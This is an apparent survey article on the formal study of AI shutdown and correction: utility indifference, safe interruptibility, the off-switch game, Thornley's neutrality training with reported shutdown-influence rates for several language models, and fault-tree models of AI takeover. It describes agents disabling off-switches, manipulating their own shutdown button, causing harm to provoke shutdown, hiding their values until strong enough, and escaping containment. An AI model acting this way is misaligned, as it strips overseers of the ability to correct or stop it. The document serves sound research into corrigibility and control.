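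A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its calculation. If its input has L bits, a tester could in principle check the output for all 2ᴸ possible inputs, so the problem is decidable. Checking them all is impractical, however, because an input of only 1,000 bits would require about 10³⁰¹ tests.

Melo and colleagues therefore suggest filtering the network's outputs through a second program, the judge, which replaces any output it rejects with a stock answer already known to be acceptable. Every final output then meets the judge's standard, and no one needs to predict what the network will do. The difficult part is writing the judge, which would have to express human values as a computable function.

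An agent calls a model repeatedly and may never stop. A counter that ends the run after a fixed number of steps restores the guarantee of halting, but limits how long the agent can work. The judge also has to consider the agent's actions together, since the whole sequence could be unacceptable even if each action is acceptable.

### Finite machines and self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting AGI to finite, halting machines does not give a general guarantee. The argument relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. It follows that no algorithm can confirm every true claim that a safety property holds across all possible finite hardware configurations.

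Gumbau Mezquita concedes that an algorithm can check one fixed, finite system. But the problem is PSPACE-hard, so every known method takes exponentially long in the worst case. His result concerns all finite systems together, so it is compatible with that of Melo and colleagues, which concerns systems designed to be checked.

The paper's second main result is that no algorithm can determine in every case whether a currently safe AGI that rewrites its own code will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita argues that using another AGI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit an AGI would also be an AGI and would need its own supervisor. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped evolving can have lasting certificates of safety, and he no longer counts these as general. On this view, any method of AI boxing will always give up some freedom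 to self-modify, some speed of checking or some exactness in the guarantee.

The argument about supervisors is weaker than the theorem. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so an AGI could be required to supply a proof of safety with each new version of itself, and a simple program could check it. The checker would reject some safe modifications because they lacked a proof, but the theorem permits this loss of completeness.

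The conclusion that only narrow systems can stay certified also depends on the definition of AGI. Gumbau Mezquita's definition requires unlimited self-modification, but a system could match people at most intellectual tasks without being able to rewrite itself. Its operator could freeze the code, check that version and treat every update as a new system. The check might still take impossibly long, and someone would first have to define harm precisely enough for a program to test for it.

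## Shutdown and correction: mathematical models

Some proposals would design an AGI's goals so that it has no reason to stop people from switching it off or correcting it, whereas containment has to work whatever the AGI's goals are. The evidence for these proposals consists mostly of proofs about idealised agents that always choose the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how well an outcome serves the agent's goal.

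### Why an agent might avoid shutdown

A machine could resist shutdown without having a survival instinct. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it has been switched off.

The philosopher David Thorstad writes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that this argument needs more premises than its defenders supply. An agent may have several goals, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Many goals would be harder to achieve if humanity died out, so an agent with such goals has a reason to accept shutdown in the cases that matter most.

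Some theorists have tried to show that resistance to shutdown is common, not just possible. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár considered a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can either shut down or move to other states that it can keep revisiting. If a reward function (a rule that scores each state) makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's score with that of one of the other states gives a reward function under which shutdown is no longer best, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. With ten such states, at least ten reward functions favor avoiding shutdown for every one that favors shutdown. If training is equally likely to produce any of these reward functions, the agent accepts shutdown at most about one time in eleven.

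Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a similar objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's values reveals little about how the agent will behave. The theorems show that many possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, but not how likely training is to produce one of those goals.

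### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The threat does not guarantee good behaviour, because it also gives the AI a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to its own destruction.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, developed this idea. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage, and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes itself or builds other systems. To make the problem manageable, Soares and colleagues studied only a shutdown button, with five requirements:

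1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

A fixed reward for obeying the shutdown button does not reliably stop an agent from trying to influence whether the button is pressed. If normal work is worth 100 and an obedient shutdown only 20, the agent will give up some reward to prevent a press. If an obedient shutdown is worth 300, the agent gains by making a press more likely, and it might do harm on purpose so that the programmers want to stop it. A reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the value the agent expects from normal work changes.

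The remedy is an adjustable payment. Let *N* be the agent's score for its normal goal and *S* its score for shutting down properly. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives *N*. If somebody does, it receives *S* + *f*, where

*f* = (expected *N* if nobody presses) − (expected *S* if somebody presses).

In the example with 100 and 20, *f* is 80, and the agent expects 100 either way. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when told to and will not give up any of its normal score to change the probability of a press. Until then, it acts exactly like an agent convinced that nobody will ever press the button. (Everitt and colleagues report a proof that indifference and this kind of ignorance are equivalent in a certain sense.)

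That conviction causes the method's failures. For example, an agent writing software for heavy construction machinery would not spend even a little time or computing power on making the machinery stop when somebody presses the button, because it plans as if nobody will. This violates the fourth requirement.

The agent may also "manage the news". Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, its expected score is 5. Suppose it could also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. Since *f* gives the agent the same 10 after a press, it builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press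 the button.

Even a perfect *f* would not settle what counts as shutting down. If the agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was still unsolved.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a later design, a safety layer for agents of any capability level, and supports it with proofs and computer simulations. Agents with this layer have an incentive to protect key parts of it. The proofs apply to "non-hostile universes", which contain no force strong enough to break the safety features.

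All these constructions need an agent with an explicit utility function that its designers can edit. Utility indifference also needs sound estimates of what would happen with and without a button press. Developers of language models train a network and find out afterwards how it behaves. They don't write a utility function, so it isn't clear where anyone would add *f*.

### Safe interruptibility

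An agent that learns by trial and error raises a different problem, because repeated interruptions may teach it to avoid being interrupted. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Trying to carry in a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable robot might learn to disable its shutdown button.

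Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily overriding the agent's decisions, not as an event in its environment. They call a learning algorithm safely interruptible if an agent using it eventually learns, despite the interruptions, to act as if no one will ever interrupt it again.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible. Q-learning estimates the value of an action by assuming that the best available action will follow, so a forced stop doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, uses the action that actually follows, whether the agent chose it or a person imposed it, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it.

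Their proof about Sarsa uses a world with two states. Without interruptions, the better route has a long-run value of 2 and the other route 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time on the better route, its value falls below 1.75 and Sarsa learns to take the other one. A small change to the algorithm fixes this: when a person interrupts, it updates its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

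They also prove a weaker version of the property for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. The proof shows that great learning ability and interruptibility are compatible, but nobody could build this agent because its calculations are uncomputable.

The Q-learning proof applies to a real system only if the system meets demanding conditions. Its world must have finitely many states, each reachable from every other, which excludes irreversible accidents. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The interruption mechanism must sometimes fail early on, so that the agent can explore, and become fully reliable only in the limit. The designers must also have specified the right reward, because the proof covers the side effects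 of interruption but not harm from a badly chosen goal.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether every algorithm can be made safe in this way. They were unsure, for example, about policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. This gap is important because developers now fine-tune language models with descendants of one such method, the 1992 algorithm REINFORCE.

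### The off-switch game

An indifferent agent has no reason either to resist shutdown or to welcome it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to give an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what the person values, so a press of the switch gives it information about its own goal.

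The robot can act at once, bypassing the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the robot believes that its planned action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot waits and the person always judges correctly, the person allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is 2 more than acting at once because the person prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 20 = 2.

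People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − *e* and the bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

9(1 − *e*) − 2*e* = 9 − 11*e*.

This exceeds 7 only if *e* is below 2/11, or about 18%. A robot that expects more mistakes than that will estimate that disabling the switch is the better choice.

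The threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident. If it puts the chance of harm at 1% instead of 10%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1*e*, so the robot defers only to a person who errs less than about 2% of the time. A robot that is certain of the person's preferences won't defer to a person who makes any errors. This is a problem for AGI, because a system that knows more than its supervisors will often be more confident than they are, sometimes with good reason.

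Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also study a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. They accept that a machine should sometimes not defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch.

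A robot that is more uncertain about the goal has a stronger incentive to defer to the person. But a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about the goal only from the person. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

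Later proofs set out the conditions for deference more fully. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch, so uncertainty is necessary for deference but may not be sufficient. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent of this type shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that people never request shutdown when it isn't needed and that the agent knows everything they have observed.

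### When the agent's beliefs are wrong

The robot in the off-switch game also has to be uncertain about the right things. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how one programming error can remove the incentive to obey. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework in which a machine tries to maximise a person's reward while learning what that reward is.)

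In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path. The risky path is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences, which the robot doesn't know. One robot in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it calculates +54 where the true value is −50. That robot rates the risky path higher whatever the person prefers, so an instruction to shut down can't change its decision, and it carries on.

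The faulty robot causes the loss of 50 in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 per game. The remaining cases can yield at most 2 each, so the game has a negative expected value however well the person plays. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can achieve an expected value of 0.9. But this works only while the robot cannot bypass the point where it would receive the instruction.

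Carey points out that people need an off-switch for when everything else has failed, so a switch that works only if the robot's beliefs and reward function are free of critical errors isn't enough. Carey would prefer a small module that can override a faulty system and is simple enough to verify rigorously, and a system that has no incentive to remove it. The paper specifies this combination but doesn't build it.

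### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a theorem in 2024 about the preferences of an agent that can press its shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. The agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

Thorstad lists six assumptions behind this result. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available, and its preferences aren't circular. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome. It doesn't mind exchanging one outcome for another that it ranks equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices. And it cares whether it has tampered with the button only because of the effects of tampering.

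Thorstad accepts the first five for the sake of argument and disputes the last. A dog that has picked up something disgusting would rather eat it, but may still drop it when told to. An AI that gives some weight to people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep running until somebody asks it to stop, and then prefer to obey. An urgent request is also evidence that continuing would be disastrous.

Thorstad is right that the theorem doesn't cover agents like this. But the reply relies on the AI having learned to care about people's wishes, or at least to interpret their warnings correctly. Carey's faulty robot shows what happens when an AI hasn't, and Thornley wants a safeguard that would still work in that case.

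Another theorem shows that an agent with complete preferences would rarely lack a preference about when it shuts down. If such an agent ranks a short run and a long run exactly equal, the slightest improvement to the long run makes it prefer the long one. Its lack of preference therefore depends on an exact balance, much like the payment *f* in utility indifference.

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes giving up completeness. Someone may prefer mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, yet have no preference between pistachio and either one. People often have such preferences, but no assignment of a single number to each flavour can represent them.

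Thornley would train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is one run of the agent. The agent would prefer a good hour's work to a bad hour's work, but would have no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run, however much better one of them became. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent with no preference between two runs chooses between them at random. He proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of different run lengths. It acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown happens, so it won't give anything up to delay shutdown. This holds even if the agent's other preferences are bad, such as a desire for more paperclips.

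One worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences might complete them to avoid trades that leave it paying for something it could have had free. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutral agents can pass up large rewards. In a two-step game where pressing a button adds three more steps, a fully neutral agent presses the button half the time, even if the extra steps would bring in a thousand times as many coins. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, but nobody has yet tested whether they are useful in the ordinary sense.

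### Tests on trained agents

Thornley's proposal is unusual in this field because researchers have trained agents to follow it. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (2026), Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to neural networks and language models.

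The agent plays the same task 32 times. Its reward depends on its score relative to the best possible score for the run length it chose, and shrinks each time it repeats a length. The agent can't remember or observe its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between short and long runs and has to choose at random.

Cullen and colleagues measure neutrality by how random the agent's choice of run length is, where 1 means an even split between two lengths and 0 means always choosing the same one. An agent that chose one length 79% of the time would score about 0.75. On new grids, the networks trained for neutrality scored 0.75 and 0.77, depending on the learning algorithm, while networks trained with an ordinary reward scored 0.00. The networks trained for neutrality also collected 11% and 17% more of the coins available for the run lengths they chose than the ordinary networks did, possibly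 because randomness kept them from memorising the training grids.

The language models answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary tasks. In one question, the model has a 65% chance of shutdown after 60,000 steps, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of shutdown after 110,000 steps, when it would score 9. It can spend effort to make the later shutdown more likely, which changes the chances to 25% and 75% but lowers the scores to 1 and 7. This raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, but a neutral model should decline because its work would score lower at either shutdown time.

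The table gives the percentage of answers in which each model paid to influence shutdown, after ordinary fine-tuning and after training for neutrality. In the low-gain test, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Main test, ordinary | Main test, neutral | Low-gain test, ordinary | Low-gain test, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0 | 67.7 | 70.9 | 44.6 |
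| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4 | 93.4 | 90.7 | 73.4 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

These figures come from the October 2026 update of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. The training affected all four models, and two of the low-gain results fell below 50%, which greater randomness alone would not explain. Still, on the main test every model gave something up to influence shutdown in about two-thirds of its answers or more, whereas a neutral agent would never have done so.

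An earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reported much better results. The average probability of influencing shutdown fell from 62% to 30% in one smaller model and from 42% to 23% in another. Cullen and colleagues then found that the order of the options partly explained some of these results. They repeated the experiments with larger models, shuffling the options and letting the models reason before answering.

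The questions also measure what a model says it would choose, whereas shutdown tests on language models measure what they do while working on a task. The team acknowledges that the training offers no guarantee about other agents the system might create, so Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement remains a problem. The main reason for preferring neutrality as a safeguard is the claim that it is easier to instil reliably than good values, which Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested.

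### Formal work of 2025 and 2026

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five requirements of Soares and colleagues across a broad class of environments. In these environments, one action shuts the agent down, after which it receives no reward, and another rewires its reward supply to deliver more than twice the highest normal rate. An agent that maximises its total reward therefore has a strong incentive to choose the rewiring.

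Nayebi proposes avoiding this problem by keeping separate rewards for safety and for the task and ranking them in strict priority, so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss of safety. This would require developers to define and measure each safety reward correctly and to train a system that follows the ranking. Nayebi also shows that checking whether an arbitrary agent is safe after someone has tampered with it is undecidable, though checking a limited number of future steps can be feasible.

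Strict priority may also lead an agent to waste resources. Soares and colleagues warned against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because it might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down. A ranked agent seems vulnerable to the same problem unless its safety rewards stop increasing once it is safe enough.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines several of these ideas. (With non-Archimedean utilities, one value can outrank another so that no amount of the lesser makes up for any loss of the greater.) In its version of the shutdown problem, a person sends the machine a shutdown instruction along with information about their preferences, and the machine can block its own shutdown or cause it. The machine's payoff is how well it satisfies those preferences, so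 Carey's objection still applies if the designers get that payoff wrong.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adapts the idea behind utility indifference to machine learning. The agent learns to predict how much reward it would have collected if it had rejected a shutdown signal. It receives that amount whether it accepts or rejects the signal, plus a bonus for accepting. Before any signal arrives, it acts as if it could reject one without penalty, so it has no reason to prevent one. The paper tests the method with a small neural network on a grid. A more capable system would need to predict this hypothetical reward accurately over far longer periods and with many more possible actions.

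None of this work shows whether an agent that starts out corrigible will stay that way. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that it might, because training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility self-correcting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the opposite case, that human power to override an agent is a disadvantage for nearly any goal the agent regards as settled. It only conjectures how far this threatens corrigibility, and reports that no existing result decides between the two views.

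## Fault trees, accident analysis and models of a development race

A proof about containment or shutdown deals with one control. Choosing between controls also requires knowing how likely each one is to fail, and how often several would fail together. Engineers in nuclear power and other hazardous industries use risk models to estimate this, and a few researchers have built them for AGI. So far the AGI models have been more useful for finding links between controls than for estimating the danger, because almost every number in them is a guess.

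### A fault tree for an AI catastrophe

A fault tree starts from an accident and works back to its causes. The event above an AND gate happens only if every event below it does. With an OR gate, any one of them is enough. For example, a house burns down if a fire starts AND nobody puts it out, and nobody puts it out if the alarm has no battery OR the residents are away. If the events are independent, the probability at an AND gate is the product of the probabilities below it. At an OR gate, it is 1 minus the probability that none of the events happens. Two independent faults with a 10% chance each give 1% at an AND gate and 19% at an OR gate.

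Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that takes control of the world from humanity. In their scenario, people build a "seed AI" that can improve its own hardware or software. It "takes off" through a series of ever more intelligent versions until one of them is able to dominate the world, and that version causes a catastrophe. AND gates join six conditions:

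1. A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
2. Somebody builds a seed AI.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely.

A control that reliably removed any one of these conditions would prevent this kind of catastrophe, but it might not prevent others. For example, the tree leaves out Sotala and Yampolskiy's slower route, the gradual handover of decisions.

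Review boards act on the second condition when they stop or redirect a risky project, and on the third when they require some containment. Barrett and Baum suggest that boards might work better against an AI modelled partly on the brain, which could need a large dedicated project, than against one that emerges from existing infrastructure such as the internet.

Barrett and Baum use "containment" broadly, for anything that stops the AI from gaining a decisive advantage. This includes isolating the system, limiting its self-improvement, having other AIs police it, and enhancing people so that they can keep up. Research on safe goals addresses the fourth condition. That branch ends in 30 separate failures, because it combines three approaches to goal safety with five ways of failing, such as a mistaken theory or a coding error, and two times of failure, before or during takeoff.

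The choice of gate in a fault tree can matter more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of measure that designers might build into a seed AI, including safe goals, goals that stay the same through self-improvement, and openness to training. Nobody knows whether an AI would need one of these or all four, so Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure fails half the time, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, the set fails only when all four fail, which happens about 6% of the time. If the AI needs all four, the set fails about 94% of the time.

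The containment branch has a similar ambiguity, apparently by accident. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if the barriers around the finished superintelligence fail. But their explanation describes a takeoff happening *and* the resulting superintelligence escaping. The explanation makes more sense than the OR gate, since a superintelligence that never exists cannot escape. If each of the two safeguards independently fails half the time, containment fails 75% of the time under the OR reading and 25% under the AND reading.

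Barrett and Baum based their fault tree on published arguments rather than data. They gave it no probabilities, because assigning them rigorously would have needed a good deal more research.

### When controls fail together

As with stacked controls, the failures at an AND gate may not be independent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a takeoff is 0.1, and that if one happens, containment fails with probability 0.5 and the system's goals are unsafe with probability 0.4. If these last two failures are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02. If they overlap as much as possible, so that containment fails whenever the goals are unsafe, the chance doubles to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04.

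The overlap also changes the value of better containment. The table shows what happens if engineers halve the chance of containment failure.

| | Risk when containment fails half the time | Risk when it fails a quarter of the time | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 (50%) |
| Greatest possible overlap | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.015 (37.5%) |

With the greatest overlap, the improvement removes more risk in absolute terms but leaves two and a half times as much. The first part of the improvement, lowering the probability of containment failure from 0.5 to 0.4, does not reduce the risk because it only removes cases in which the goals were safe anyway.

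Some overlap seems likely, because an AI with unsafe goals has more motive to escape than one with safe goals, and a developer in a hurry may neglect both containment and training. But if operators relaxed containment only for systems whose goals really were safe, the two failures would never coincide and the risk in this example would be zero. The three separate probabilities are therefore compatible with any risk from 0 to 0.04.

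An analyst needs the probability that containment fails *when the goals are unsafe*, which is 0.5 in the independent case and 1 in the overlapping case. A container's record with cooperative systems provides little evidence about this probability, because those systems had no reason to try to escape.

Statisticians have tools for modeling failures that depend on one another. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) recommends Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that feed into it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) also lists copulas, functions that describe how strongly uncertain quantities move together. With either tool, an analyst would have to state the dependence explicitly, but someone would still have to measure or estimate its strength.

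### Numbers for a disagreement between two experts

*Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) puts probabilities into the tree to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, who disagree about three of the six conditions.

Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which an AI hides its real values until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel thinks an AI with bad values would give itself away first, because sustained deception is difficult. Bostrom considers it very hard to give an AI human values, while Goertzel thinks it is harder than teaching an AI most other things but not extraordinarily hard. If people get the values wrong, Bostrom expects the AI to protect whatever goals it has. Goertzel thinks superintelligent minds may converge on shared values, though he grants that people might find some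 versions of these abhorrent.

| Probability that | On Bostrom's view | On Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| people fail to make the goals safe | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| the AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

Multiplying down the columns gives a 0.51 chance of catastrophe on Bostrom's view and a 0.10 chance on Goertzel's. Using the weights in the last column, which reflect how convincing Baum and colleagues found each argument, gives a chance of about 0.25.

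Baum and colleagues inferred these figures themselves from Bostrom's and Goertzel's writings "with little effort", mainly for illustration. For convenience, they treated the other three conditions as certain. They thought 0.25 was probably too high, possibly by several orders of magnitude. For example, a 0.1 chance that anyone builds a seed AI would reduce 0.25 to 0.025.

Bostrom's total is about five times Goertzel's, and most of the difference comes from their figures for making the AI's goals safe. These differ by a factor of 2.25 for people making the goals safe and 1.9 for the AI doing so itself, while the figures for containment differ by a factor of only 1.2. Settling the argument about treacherous turns would therefore do little to bring the totals together. This conclusion depends on the team's assumption that the treacherous turn has only a small effect on containment, which they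 made because containment also depends on things like the speed of takeoff.

Dependence also affects how an analyst combines opinions. Giving both men equal weight on each question separately produces a risk of 0.26. An analyst who thinks one of them is right about everything, but is unsure which, would instead average their overall estimates of 0.51 and 0.10, which gives about 0.31. The second figure is higher because that calculation keeps the pessimistic answers together.

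Baum and colleagues used the model to consider how strictly to confine an AI, and found that one control could weaken another. Strict confinement makes escape less likely, but it may also deprive the AI of the contact with people from which it could learn their values. On Goertzel's figures, halving the chance of containment failure would bring no gain if confinement also doubled the chance of unsafe goals from 0.4 to 0.8. On Bostrom's figures, the chance of unsafe goals is already 0.9 and can only rise to 1, so the same halving would reduce the overall risk from 0.51 to about 0.29 even in the worst case. These results fit the positions the two have taken, since Bostrom has proposed isolating the scientists on a single international project and Goertzel has argued that an open project would be safer.

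Baum and colleagues did not estimate either effect. They point out that developers might avoid the trade-off by putting a large collection of human decisions and ethical writing inside the container.

### Quantitative models of 2025 and 2026

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) proposes replacing some of the guesses with measurements, by breaking a route to harm into steps and linking each step to something a tester can measure. In a cyberattack, for example, the bottleneck might be moving through a large codebase, which attackers rarely manage without a language model. If AI raised the success rate at that step from 2% to 20% and changed nothing else, the whole attack would be ten times as likely to succeed.

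The benchmark score in such a model is measured, but experts still have to judge how often attackers succeed without AI and how much an AI with a given score would help them. The US nuclear regulator also uses expert judgement to estimate risks, though its experts know far more about reactors than anyone knows about AGI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) develops the approach further, estimating the harm that would occur without AI and then the difference that AI makes. This suits cyberattacks, because there are records of them from before AI, but there is no such baseline for a takeover by an AGI.

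*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes how analysts can update an expert's opinion as test results come in. The result depends on how firmly the expert held the opinion. Suppose two experts both think a container fails half the time, but one is as confident as if they had seen 1 failure in 2 trials, and the other as if they had seen 20 in 40. If the container then passes 20 new tests, the first expert should now estimate a failure rate of 1 in 22, or about 5%, and the second 20 in 60, or about 33%. For AGI, it is also unclear whether tests on present systems should count as trials at all.

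*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that a single probability is the wrong way to express most of this uncertainty. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with three sides seen, one with a star and two blank. The evidence supports a star on one side in six, which he calls Belief. It rules out a star on two sides, so the Plausibility of a star is four in six. The gap between the two figures is ignorance, and reducing it requires looking at the other three sides rather than rolling more dice.

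An expert who gives AI catastrophe a probability of 25% might mean that the evidence is 25% for and 75% against, or might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance, which is also three to one against. Lohn suggests asking experts separately how strong the evidence is on each side. The difference could be large for a fault tree. Suppose the Belief and Plausibility are 0.01 and 0.5 for a takeoff, 0.2 and 0.9 for containment failure, and 0.1 and 0.8 for unsafe goals. If the evidence on each is independent, the Belief in catastrophe is 0.0002 and its Plausibility is 0.36. These inputs are again invented, but a range that wide seems a fairer description of present knowledge than 0.25.

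Surveys can supply opinions for such models, but the opinions vary widely. Lohn cites one study in which a sceptical group and a concerned group differed 250-fold on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of a workshop on the subject, finds that analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still difficult to use for prioritising controls or comparing policies, which are decisions such models should help with.

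### Accident analysis of imaginary systems

A fault tree includes only failures that somebody has thought of. Human-factors researchers have tried to find others by describing an imaginary AGI in detail and then introducing failures into each part of the description in turn.

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical AGI called MILTON that manages the roads of one Australian state in about 2050. MILTON directs autonomous vehicles, road signs and surveillance systems, and a team of technicians and computer scientists oversees it. Its goals are to make road transport safer, more efficient, less polluting and cheaper to run.

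The researchers drew a network of five main tasks with 37 subtasks and a network of 33 agents, from cyclists and police to insurers and phone apps. They also listed 41 kinds of information that would pass between them, such as crash data or MILTON's own plans. For each link, they then asked what would happen if the information did not arrive. For example, MILTON can't learn to prevent new kinds of crash if it doesn't get crash data, and its controllers can't tell whether it is still following their instructions if they don't get its plans.

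They found 363 risks, 141 from broken links between tasks and 222 from broken links between agents. Most concerned road safety or efficiency. Poor public relations came up 73 times, because the government may have to remove MILTON if people distrust it enough. Nobody seems to have raised this as an AGI risk before. Twenty-one risks involved MILTON escaping human control, and three involved self-preservation.

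A count like this does not measure danger, because it includes no probabilities and would grow if the researchers divided the same tasks more finely. The information about existing roads came from published research and an existing model of the Australian road system, but everything about MILTON is imagined. One researcher broke the links and colleagues reviewed the results, but nobody outside the team validated them.

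The method also covers only information that fails to arrive. McLean and colleagues go beyond this when they suggest that MILTON might use social media to turn the public against human drivers, or recommend abolishing the road system. These are speculations about MILTON's motives, which breaking links can't confirm or refute.

McLean and colleagues recommend controls that follow from the risks. For example, they say developers should use complete and varied training data and design the AGI to cope when information is missing. They also say controllers should be able to see what the AGI knows, what it is simulating and what it plans to do. They did not test any of these controls, even in a simulation, and they call for further research to develop them.

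Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *When tomorrow comes*, applied the same method to an imaginary combat aircraft run by an AGI. They combined it with a companion method in which the analyst breaks nodes instead of links, removing a function from a description of the system and working out the consequences. They sorted the results into risks of sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, superintelligence, over-control and enfeeblement.

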